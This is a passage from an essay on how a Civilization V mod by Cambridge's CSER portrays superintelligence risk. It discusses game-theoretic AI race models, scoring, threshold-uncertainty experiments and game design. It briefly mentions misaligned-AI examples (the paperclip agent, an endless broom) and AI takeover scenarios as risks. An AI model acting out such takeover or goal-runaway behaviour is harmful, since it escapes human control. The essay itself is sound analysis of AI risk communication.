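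If the disaster is uncertain, players have to replay the game many times to learn how often it happens, and most people won't do that with a game as long as Civilization. This problem came up in the MetaFilter discussion. One participant had played the space-empire game Stellaris without ever getting its AI rebellion, and guessed that it happened about one time in five.

The complaint about slavery relies heavily on assumptions about what happens inside the safety labs, which no rule describes. Unlike a slave, an AI that was successfully aligned would have no wishes for a master to override, although one might still object to creating such a willing servant. But by not describing the labs' work, the mod left readers to guess. After reading Cook's description, one participant in the MetaFilter discussion suggested giving AI civil rights so that it would have less reason to hurt people, and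 another answered that AI isn't a person and can't be enslaved. They ended up discussing a robot revolt, which was far from what CSER had meant to teach.

As for branding, growing the field was one of the aims Avin announced, and that growth would benefit CSER. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer granted that the centre stands to gain from exaggerating the threat, at least until people stop trusting it. But researchers who sincerely believed the world was neglecting a serious danger would also want publicity and colleagues. Players can't tell from the charge whether the rules are wrong, but it gives them a reason to check for themselves.

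Avin concedes part of the case about authority in his own survey of ways to explore the future of AI. He writes that fiction writers face little accountability for misleading pictures of AI, and that what entertains people may not be a useful guide to the future. He thinks interactive fiction, in which he includes the mod, has similar limitations and is also restricted by what a team can represent well on a limited budget. He also thinks video games hardly meet the call for the public to help imagine a technology's future, because players act only inside a world that somebody else has built. He prefers role-play, in which experts and other people explore a scenario together.

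### The arguments in the encyclopedia

Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer called many of Cook's points good but disagreed that the mod exaggerates the threat. In the reviewer's opinion, the mod explains the threat so little that players might dismiss it.

During play, the reviewer saw some relevant quotations when researching new technologies but not much else, so the review adds explanations that the mod seemed to lack. It borrows the writer Sam Harris's argument that intelligence is a matter of processing information, that people will keep improving machines that process it, and that humans are nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. If all of that is true, only something like an extinction would stop superintelligence from arriving eventually. To explain the danger, the review uses an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which an enchanted broom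 is ordered to fill a cauldron. The broom never stops working, for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips.

The reviewer was playing the mod to judge how well it portrays the risk, but discovered only after finishing that it includes detailed entries on its new technologies and wonders in the Civilopedia, the game's built-in encyclopedia. These entries contain the key arguments, but nothing in the game had drawn attention to them. The reviewer expected most people to miss them, since experienced Civilization players have little reason to open the encyclopedia.

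The reviewer wanted an AI adviser to replace the game's science adviser and give the arguments at suitable moments. For example, when a player builds a first research lab, the adviser could explain why nobody yet knows how to make the resulting AI safe. This would barely interrupt a long game. It would rely on words instead of rules, but that is a fair concession because the rules don't contain this part of the argument.

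An adviser would also partly answer Cook. Players who see only the counter have to take the danger on Cambridge's authority, but an adviser could give them reasons they can disagree with. The adviser could also mention how contested the matter is. The reviewer points out that a chapter title in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks whether doom is the default outcome, and that even Bostrom hesitates to answer with a firm yes, although his arguments build up to one. The reviewer adds that this position is far from the scientific consensus.

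### Technology as a single ladder

Some of the mod's claims about the world come from Civilization itself. Critics have long objected that the series presents technology as a series of steps leading every people to the same modern world. *Cultural Success in Civ V*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, describes the game's progress as following "distinctly presentist lines", which make history seem to lead to the present day. One way to win requires the Apollo Program. Another has the rest of the world buying the winner's blue jeans and listening to its pop music, even when the winner is an ancient civilization such as Carthage.

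CSER's mod replaces the spaceship with superintelligence as the end point of scientific research. The rules therefore imply that science leads to superintelligence for anyone who pursues it far enough, though Avin never announced this as part of the message. Players can refuse to build it and win through culture or conquest, but they can't direct research towards another kind of AI that is useful and less dangerous, because the technology tree has no such branch.

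In the mod, safety comes late in every game, whatever players do. This is awkward for people who study existential risk, because some of them think humanity should try to change the order of inventions. Bostrom proposed in 2002 slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an idea he calls differential technological development.

Some people doubt that Civilization can or should do better. One participant in the MetaFilter discussion defended it as a very good war game and doubted that any model could do justice to five thousand years of history and still be fun. Another said its view of progress made it "a terrible medium" for a serious and complex message.

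Modders don't have to accept the game's fixed order of technologies, however. In *Modding the History of Science*, Trevor Owens describes Civilization modders who build their own models of the history, sociology and philosophy of science inside the game, and criticize each other's. A later game in the series, Civilization: Beyond Earth, replaced the technology tree with a web that players explore outwards in several directions. CSER could have kept the tree but varied it, so that safety research came first in some games and last in others. Players who had tried both could then have judged how much of the danger came from the delay in safety research.

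## When building AI is how you win

In CSER's mod, research labs produce the points that win the game but also raise the counter that ends it. The rule that makes AI worth building therefore rewards the behavior the mod's makers want to warn people about. Players who want to win have a reason to build more labs, and those with close rivals have a reason to build them before there are enough safety labs to match.

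Rewarding players for building labs gives them hours of practice at getting to superintelligence first, but the makers couldn't solve this by taking the reward away. If labs only raised the counter, no sensible player would build one, and the game wouldn't show why anyone would create something that might kill them.

### Whether the temptation is the lesson

One defence of the mod is that the conflict is the lesson. CSER wanted players to experience difficult decisions, and a decision isn't difficult unless the wrong choice is appealing in some way. A player who gives in to that appeal learns that people can join an AI race without being stupid or wicked.

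People outside the game face the same pressure to build AI as a player of the mod with a fast-growing rival next door. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced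 a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

The case against the mod is that it rewards players for giving in to the temptation to race. A reckless player who reaches the research target before the counter fills gets the same victory as a careful one. Expecting a race can also help cause one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that talk of a race may undermine cooperation over responsible AI. A game in which every leader races is a vivid form of such talk, and players may come away thinking that competent leaders race and that rivals never hold back.

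Both things could happen, to different players or even to the same one. But it is hard to learn that racing is a mistake from a game where racing is the best strategy. Whether it is the best strategy depends largely on how the designers score the endings.

### What second place is worth

In a hypothetical game simpler than the mod, a player can either be cautious or race. Cautious play keeps the world safe but wins only 5% of the time. Racing destroys the world in half of all games, and the player wins 40% of the rest, or 20% overall.

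| | Player wins | Rival wins | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Racing | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A player who cares only about victory will race to build AI, because racing raises their chance of winning from 5% to 20%. The games in which everyone dies don't change this choice, because a rival would have won most of them anyway, and to this player extinction is no worse than losing to a rival.

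Now suppose that victory is worth 1, surviving under someone else's victory is worth 0.6, and extinction is worth 0. Caution is then worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.62, and racing is worth 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.38. Caution is now much better than racing, even though AI is as dangerous as before.

In this example, caution is better whenever second place is worth more than about 0.23, so the designer could set its value well below 0.6. The designer can also leave second place at 0 and take points away for extinction. Any penalty above 0.3 then makes caution better. For a player who only wants to maximise the score, a penalty of 1.5 points has the same effect as valuing second place at 0.6.

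Scoring can't remove the temptation to race if the rivals are reckless, though. The example assumes that the player's caution is enough to save the world. If the rivals' racing instead destroys the world 40% of the time even when the player is careful, caution is worth only 60% of 0.62, or about 0.37, and racing is again very slightly better. A player in that position needs a way to influence the rivals as well as a reason to care about survival.

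### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams reason like this about each other. Each team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

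A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the team values only its own success. At e = 0.4, a rival's success is worth 0.6, as in the second calculation above. When the maximum μ is large, skill usually decides the race, but when it is small, a team can overtake a more skilful one by dropping its precautions.

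The teams' safety levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε / μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse / μ.
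- It would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε / n.

The teams keep cutting safety as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so. They stop at s = μ / (en), or choose complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

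| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.4 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Only its own | 67% | 52% | 83% | 68% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 35% | 83% | 60% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Adding teams increases it, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. But adding teams reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the risk of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

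Even the people who derived the result were surprised that the world is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When teams can see each other's capability, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. But at the lower enmity in the table, teams that know everybody's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, so secrecy isn't always safer than openness.

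All of this follows from the assumptions, several of which are generous simplifications. Each team chooses its safety level once, every team is equally hostile to every other, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the mod, however, every lab in the world adds to the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to the mod's rule by modeling research itself as a hazard to everyone.

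Roussel and colleagues change the model in another way. Their players are two states that can either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause altogether, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the whole benefit of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small, and especially if the states are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, each state may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A game designer can use the model to see how the same two choices can produce a race or a truce, depending on how the players value the endings and how far apart the players are. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause.

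### The player who is far ahead

In Civilization, one player normally wins and everyone else loses, as in the first calculation. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer, who was far ahead, felt no pressure to race, even though this scoring ought to make players race frantically.

The race model gives the same result. When teams know everybody's capability, the runner-up could always overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. Doing so risks disaster, so the runner-up gives up if the leader's project is already so risky that undercutting it isn't worthwhile. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the runner-up still prefers to give up, which is the leader's lead divided by e. When only victory counts (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, but a lead of 1 allows complete safety. It is therefore realistic for a leader to be careful and still win, but the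 mod's warning is mainly about close races.

The reviewer blamed Civilization more than the mod, saying that the late game is by far Civilization's weakest part and that this makes most of the mod's problems as a game intractable. Jon Shafer, the lead designer of Civilization V, agrees about the late game. In the Rock Paper Shotgun interview *Jon Shafer on designing Civilization 5, joining Paradox and making strategy games*, he said that nobody finishes games of Civilization. He thought the first 200 turns were great but that turns 200 to 500 hadn't been all that great in any game of the series. Most of the fun is in exploring the map and expanding across it, and both are over about halfway through. After that, players mostly add to what they already have.

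CSER put its entire argument in that second half. The suggested start in the modern era helps because it gives the player a new map to explore. A modder could go further and let trailing civilizations research faster, so that the leader always has a rival close behind.

There is some evidence that people respond to a rival's behaviour in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play a simple AI race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

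The results did not support the experimenters' predictions that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. People who faced up to a 90% chance of a setback chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced up to 60%. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move, and people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

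The evidence about being ahead is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to take a risk, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Leaders who had just made an unsafe move did not show this caution. Also, only the player who took the risk suffered the setback, so a designer can't learn from the experiment how people treat a danger that threatens everybody.

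### Restarting and spoiling

A player whose video game ends in extinction can start a new one. When Kotaku reported that the mod's superintelligence could bring instant defeat, the writer joked that he lost most of his games anyway, so "what is there to lose".

Being able to restart makes racing more attractive, even to a player who dislikes losing. In the example above, a player who races and restarts after every defeat needs five games on average to get a win, while a cautious player needs twenty. On average, the world ends two and a half times before the racer wins. If extinction comes early, it also saves the time the player would have spent finishing a lost game.

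Players also abandon games long before they lose. Shafer told Rock Paper Shotgun that the temptation to quit is very strong when things go wrong in Civilization, because failing isn't fun and recovery isn't always possible. Players who quit then never see what happens when a desperate leader has to choose between a dangerous project and defeat. If they reload an earlier save instead, they may see it many times, but they mainly learn how many labs they can safely build in the game.

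Some strategy games offer an "ironman" mode, which keeps only one save so that players can't go back a few turns, but they can still start a new game. A teacher who runs several games with the same group could add up the scores, so that an extinction in the first game still counts against players in the last. However, this gives players less freedom to experiment, and being able to fail safely is one of the main reasons to use a game.

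Players who know they can't win create a different problem. If second place and extinction are both worth nothing, such a player loses nothing by filling the risk counter. A plan with even a 1% chance of winning is worth trying, though it kills everyone the other 99% of the time. The player can also threaten to fill the counter unless the leader helps, and the threat is believable because the player has nothing to lose by carrying it out.

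Something similar happens in Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise in which teams have their own ways to win but can also lose together. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe "bad losers" in quite a few of the 43 games they reviewed. In these games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting the most advanced AI. A government might reasonably fear a rival's permanent dominance, or doubt that the rival's AI was safe, so the attacks weren't necessarily spite. But the facilitators also call the exercise implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain tends to be another's loss, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a team attacks because of the story or because it is about to lose a game.

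In the most extreme version of this behaviour, enmity would be above 1, meaning that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside. A game designer can't do the same, because a player who has been losing for four hours may well briefly prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

### Graded endings and shared victory

The obvious remedy is to replace victory and defeat with graded endings. The designer could award the most points for winning, a good number for surviving under a tolerable rival, fewer for surviving under a tyrant, and none for extinction. A losing player would then still have points to protect, and would forfeit them by carrying out a threat to end the world.

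If second place is worth nearly as much as victory, players have little reason to race and never learn why anyone would. If it is worth almost nothing, racing is clearly the better choice. The decision is hardest when racing and holding back are about equally good, which in the example happens when second place is worth around 0.23. A designer who wants players to feel the dilemma should set the value near that point, though a higher value would encourage them to behave well.

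The numbers are also moral judgments, and players may not share them. The designer Chris Crawford ran into this problem with *Balance of the Planet*, his 1990 game about the environment. To weigh a factory's economic value against deaths from its pollution, he had to put a value on human life, and no value would satisfy everyone. In a game about AI, the players could discuss the values before they start. One player might think that life under a rival's superintelligence is barely worth having, while another sees little difference between American and Chinese control. They would then discover how much their disagreement affects the risks they are willing to take.

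Graded scores still work only if players care about points. Someone who has spent years playing Civilization to win may read "survived, 60 points" as a defeat.

Letting every civilization that contributes to a joint, safe AI project win together changes more. In the race model, this reduces both the enmity and the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend real-life versions of it, including joint projects and mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a related idea, an agreement by AI firms to share extraordinary profits. With two firms, μ and e both at 1, and capabilities public, the paper's formula gives each firm an expected payoff of 0.17 from the race. If both took every precaution, each could expect 0.5, even though neither cares at all about the other's success.

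Some players want endings like this. One participant in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* wanted more games that, like Alpha Centauri (a 1999 relative of Civilization set on another planet), can end in ways other than domination by a single faction.

A shared victory can also make a game dull if everyone agrees to cooperate on the first turn and nobody has a reason to cheat. A game could avoid this by using the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, in which everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race but each player worries about being the only one to stop. Designers can sustain that worry by letting players research in secret, offering a larger prize to one who wins alone, and making inspections possible but expensive. The players still have a conflict, but they can resolve it with a verifiable agreement.

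### Balance of Power

Crawford had faced the problem of reward earlier, when he was designing a game about nuclear war. Atari laid him off in March 1984. He had made a successful wargame there and could have sold another, but he was a pacifist and uneasy about profiting from war. As he explains in *Chris Crawford on Designing the Game "Balance of Power"*, he decided to make an "unwar game". He knew plenty of games in which players were supposed to be nice to each other, but they bored him because they had no conflict. So he looked for a conflict between superpowers that could stay nonviolent.

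In *Balance of Power* (1985), the player is either the President of the United States or the General Secretary of the Soviet Union and tries to increase the country's prestige, which depends on how well other countries like it, weighted by their military strength. The chapter *Balance of Power* on Crawford's website, Erasmatazz, explains how this leads to crises. A superpower might send weapons to rebels in a country friendly to the other side. If the other superpower objects, the two take turns choosing whether to escalate or back down. Whoever backs down loses prestige. If neither does, the crisis reaches DefCon 1, which starts a nuclear war that both sides lose.

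At that point, Crawford's game displays a short message that there will be no animated mushroom cloud and that "We do not reward failure." Most games of the period would have shown an explosion. Crawford had noticed that players will start a war just to see a spectacular disaster, which makes the disaster a kind of reward. *Nuclear War*, a satirical game from 1989, does reward disaster. The winner is whoever still has some population when everyone else is dead, and a victorious computer leader jumps for joy in the middle of a wasteland.

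Some players hated Crawford's ending. *Chris Crawford's Games Sucked* calls the message a snotty little lecture and prefers an earlier game, *Geopolitique 1990*, in which players who blundered into a war then had to fight it. It also complains that a single mistake ended Crawford's game. That is a little unfair, since either side can normally back down at several stages of a crisis, though a war could also start by accident once tensions were high. But the complaint does point to a real drawback, because a blank screen denies players both a reward and any picture of what they have done, which the designer of a game about catastrophe might want them to think about.

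The message deals only with the last step. Up to that point, *Balance of Power* rewards players for coming close to war. In Erasmatazz's *Appendix*, Crawford describes a crisis over the Philippines in one of his own games. Knowing that he risked an accidental nuclear war, he escalated once more, to DefCon 3. The Soviets backed down. He called it too close for comfort, collected 17 points of prestige and congratulated himself. With worse luck, the same decision would have killed everyone. Crawford had designed an "unwar" game and still gave in to the temptation to escalate. This could mean that the lesson worked as intended, or it could illustrate what can go wrong with it.

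His original plan had no such reward. *Early Efforts* reproduces his April 1984 proposal for *Arms Race*, a game in which the President governs from 1960 and wins just by reaching 2000 without starting a nuclear war. Alliances with small countries all over the world would have created pressure by dragging the President into their disputes. A superintelligence game could copy this by making survival to a certain date the only way to win. Players would then need another reason to build AI, such as a disease to cure, a failing economy or voters who want what neighbouring countries have.

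## Showing players a risk that is uncertain in reality

To weigh the danger of AI against its rewards, players need some idea of how great the danger is. CSER's mod gives them a counter and the exact number at which everyone loses. In reality, nobody knows such a number or how much a given piece of safety research would help. A designer who wants to represent this uncertainty honestly has to make the game harder to plan for, and perhaps less fair.

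### Why designers show the number

A player choosing between a research lab and a safety lab needs to know what each would do. Most choices in Civilization are easier because players already know something about the options. In Mindjack's *Sid Meier* (2022), the creator of Civilization says that players choosing between the wheel and currency "feel they understand the decision" because everyone knows those ideas. Few people know what goes on in an AI safety lab, so players depend on the number the game shows them.

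A visible limit also makes defeat feel fair. Game Developer's *Sid Meier's Lessons on Gamer Psychology* covers Meier's keynote at the 2010 Game Developers Conference, where he said that players take credit for success but often blame the game when they lose. When something random happens to them, "paranoia sets in" and they suspect the computer of being difficult on purpose. Such a player would resent losing a winning game after ten hours because of a number they had never seen.

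Meier puts the player's enjoyment ahead of realism. In VentureBeat's *Quotes from Sid Meier's keynote GDC speech* (2010), he says that he tries to make his games "true and real" but that what he thought he knew was wrong. According to the official summary of the talk, *The Psychology of Game Design (Everything You Know Is Wrong)*, facts and formulas have to "take a back seat" to the player's psychology. For example, Meier once considered making civilizations rise and fall in Civilization, as real ones do, but he concluded that players want constant progress. An AI catastrophe that destroys a thriving civilization without warning is the kind of fall he left out.

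Players may object to losing even when a game has shown them the risk. Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* describes how Meier tested battles in the console game Civilization Revolution. Before each battle, players saw the strength of both sides. At 1.5 against 0.5, the stronger side had a 25% chance of losing, but testers on that side expected to win every time. They accepted some defeats at 2 to 1 but not at 20 to 10, which is the same ratio. Meier changed the calculation so that players won more of the battles they expected to win, and later made it take their recent results into account.

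These changes made the game more enjoyable, but they would be a bad idea in a game about catastrophe. If the screen showed a 25% chance of disaster but the program used 5%, players would learn not to worry much about a 25% chance.

### An unknown limit

The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer's main objection to the mod as a lesson was that players know exactly when the AI will take over. In reality, much of the danger comes from not knowing when a takeover will become possible. Nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe either, which the reviewer called the strongest argument for starting early. But the reviewer admitted that a long game with a sudden, unknowable end didn't sound like much fun. The reviewer wanted the mod to acknowledge the inaccuracy and wasn't sure the rule should change.

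If players know that the first 799 points of risk do no harm and the 800th kills everyone, they can safely stop at 799.

Suppose instead that the game secretly picks the limit at the start, with every value from 400 to 1,200 equally likely. The average is still 800. For a count c within that range, the chance that disaster has already struck is (c − 400) / 800. At a count of 600 the chance is 25%, the same as the chance of losing the battles that Meier's testers expected to win every time. At 799 it is about 50%.

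The table applies both rules to the invented game from earlier, in which the world starts with ten research labs and the player needs 400 research points.

| Player's choice | Counter when the player has 400 points | Limit known to be 800 | Limit anywhere from 400 to 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five safety labs | 500 | Player wins | 12.5% chance of disaster |
| Five more research labs, no safety labs | 675 | Player wins | 34% chance of disaster |
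| Five safety labs, working only after turn 50 | 750 | Player wins | 44% chance of disaster |
| One safety lab | 900 | Everyone loses | 62.5% chance of disaster |
| No safety labs | 1,000 | Everyone loses | 75% chance of disaster |

The unknown limit fixes a problem in the original game, where a reckless player with nine research labs was as certain to win as a careful one, and won sooner. With the limit unknown, the careful player wins 87.5% of the time and the reckless one about 66%, so even a player who cares only about victory should build the safety labs unless a rival is close to winning.

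A player who knows the range can still avoid the danger completely. In this example, a sixth safety lab would hold the counter at 400 on the winning turn, so 400 becomes the new known limit. The designer could keep the range secret as well, but then players would have nothing to reason with.

Players may also draw the wrong conclusion from surviving. Someone who reaches 600 unharmed has learned that the limit is above 600, but might decide that the warnings were exaggerated. The next 100 points are in fact more dangerous than the previous 100, because fewer possible values remain for the limit. The chance that the next 100 points bring disaster is 12.5% at a count of 400, about 17% at 600, and 50% at 1,000.

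Michael Cook objected that the mod makes disaster certain unless players prevent it. Hiding the limit would not answer his objection, because disaster would still be certain by the time the counter reached 1,200. To represent his doubts, the game would need some worlds where the counter has no limit, with no way for players to tell which kind they were in.

### What happens when a group doesn't know the limit

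In the table, an unknown limit gives a single player more reason to be careful, but it can give a group less reason when each member must contribute their own share toward safety. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip contributed, but if the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could lose their own money. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but they didn't have to keep their pledges. Then they all chose their actual contributions at the same time.

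Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the number after they had paid. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether students knew the size of the loss, which was either a known €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

When students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each gave far less than promised. When students didn't know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that they were certain to fail. The other four had at best a 20% chance of avoiding the loss, and all four lost. With the loss fixed at €15, groups contributed an average of 150.9 chips when they knew the threshold and 77.2 when they didn't, although the groups that didn't know it had proposed higher targets. Uncertainty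 about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

The prices explain why. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else gives 15, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, a €1 chip returns €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, but nine-tenths of that goes to other people. If nobody buys the €1 chips, the group can't get past 100.

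By the same reasoning, a narrower range should restore cooperation. If the threshold is between 145 and 155, each chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points and returns €1.55, compared with only €0.80 if the threshold is between 140 and 160. Cooperation should return when the range narrows to about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, 100 for each range, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

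| Chips needed | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results for the first and last rows match the 2012 experiment exactly, so they probably come from the same groups. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other. But the drop between the second and third rows is striking, since the students in those two rows faced almost the same problem.

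Hiding the limit in a multiplayer game about AI could therefore make disaster more likely, because it gives each player a reason to leave safety to the others. A designer might want this, because it shows why rivals can fail to cooperate even when they all fear the same catastrophe. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about the climate threshold can never fall to near zero, so he doesn't expect better science to remove the problem in climate policy. He and Dannenberg recommend enforcement by other means, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In a game, players could sign a treaty that lets them cut off trade with anyone who neglects safety.

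These results don't apply directly to someone playing the mod alone, since the computer's civilizations won't react to an unknown limit as the students did unless somebody programs them to. The experiments were also much simpler than a strategy game. The students chose only once, and nobody could win by finishing first. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell the students that the experiment had anything to do with climate. This makes the result easier to apply to other dangers, but we can learn little from it about how people behave when they care about the subject.

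Players may do better when they can see what others contribute. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play for ten rounds and see everyone's contributions after each. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group paid too little. Groups that knew they needed $120 paid $119 on average, while groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240 paid $101. The gap was much smaller than in the one-shot experiment, but with a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold would have avoided the loss, compared with only 30% of those that didn't. The paper also cites earlier work in which people cooperated more under an uncertain threshold than with no threshold at all. Players may therefore take some care if they know that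 a limit exists, even if they don't know where it is.

### Safety bought by the unit

The chips in these experiments always worked, and the mod's safety labs always work too. Players buy a lab as they would buy a granary, knowing its price and effect.

Players learn from this rule that safety needs investment, which competes with other things they want. They also learn to leave room for safety in their plans, because the labs become available after the means of doing dangerous research. These useful lessons would be harder to see if spending on safety sometimes had no effect.

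Unlike a granary, real safety research may fail, because researchers may not know in advance which approach will work. Suppose that in the invented game each safety lab tries a different approach, with a 50% chance of working. Each lab that succeeds slows the counter by 1 per turn, and the others do nothing. With the limit known to be 800, the player needs three successful labs to win with turns to spare. Building five labs guaranteed victory under the original rule, but under this one it gives only a 50% chance of getting at least three successes. Building ten raises the chance to about 95%. If all the labs rely on the same approach, though, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 50% no matter how many more the player builds. A game with this rule could teach players to try different approaches as well as to spend money on safety.

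A game that hides the quality of each lab but shows a counter of research progress would leave out the harder question of whether the research has worked. Players can watch how fast the counter moves for a few turns, work out how many labs are any good, and replace the failures. Developers of a real superintelligence might have no such measure. To include that uncertainty in a game, the designer has to make the counter less reliable.

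### Hidden limits, random disasters and false readings

The simplest change is to keep the counter accurate and hide the limit. This reduces fairness more than clarity, since players can still see which actions are dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg's procedure suggests a way to make it fairer. The students knew the range before they chose and played five practice rounds, and in the 2012 experiment one of them started the wheel that drew the limit in front of the others. A strategy game can't wait until the end to draw the limit, but it could seal the number at the start and reveal it afterwards, so that players can see it wasn't changed during play. Designers could also keep the game short. A player who loses a twenty-minute game through bad luck can try again, and after several games will have some feeling for the odds.

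The game could also give each turn a chance of disaster that rises with the number of research labs. People may badly misjudge how small chances add up, even though the rule looks clear. At 1% per turn, the chance of disaster within 100 turns is about 63%. Players who feel cheated when they lose to a 25% risk are unlikely to plan for a 1% risk, so the game should also show the total chance of disaster over the next 50 or 100 turns.

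A hidden limit and a chance per turn also represent different kinds of danger. With a hidden limit, a player who stops the counter at 600 and survives is safe for as long as it stays there. With a chance per turn, stopping the counter only keeps the danger from growing, and a civilization facing a 1% risk each turn will more likely than not be destroyed within 70 turns. A hidden limit therefore suits a danger that comes from crossing a threshold, such as building a system too capable to control, while a chance per turn suits one that returns every time somebody runs a dangerous system.

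Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, studied groups that had to reach a target to avoid a tipping point but did not know the deadline. The uncertainty encouraged people to reciprocate and also to polarize. A multiplayer game with an uncertain deadline could be interesting, though it would not necessarily make players cautious.

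Designers who use chance can limit the worst luck. In World of Warcraft, players blamed the random number generator when they went a long time without finding an item they needed, so Rob Pardo's team at Blizzard raised the chance of finding it after each kill until it reached 100%. A game about AI could start with no chance of disaster and raise it gradually. This would spare players from dying on the third turn, but it would also teach them that the early steps are always safe.

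Tests that sometimes give false readings come closest to the problem of not knowing whether safety research has worked. Suppose one in five AI projects in a game is unsafe, and players can buy a test that catches 80% of the unsafe projects but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 projects, 76 pass, and four of those are unsafe, so launching a project that passed carries a risk of about 5%, down from 20% without the test. Of the 24 that fail, eight are safe, and the player may lose the race by abandoning them.

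A rule like this is better than a safety score because players have to decide how much evidence is enough. It is also the hardest to make clear. Players will think the program is broken if they don't know that the test can be wrong, and even if they do know, they may read a pass as a guarantee. In a role-play exercise, a human facilitator can judge whether an AI is safe and explain the result, but a video game has only its rules and a few lines of text.

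### Warning incidents

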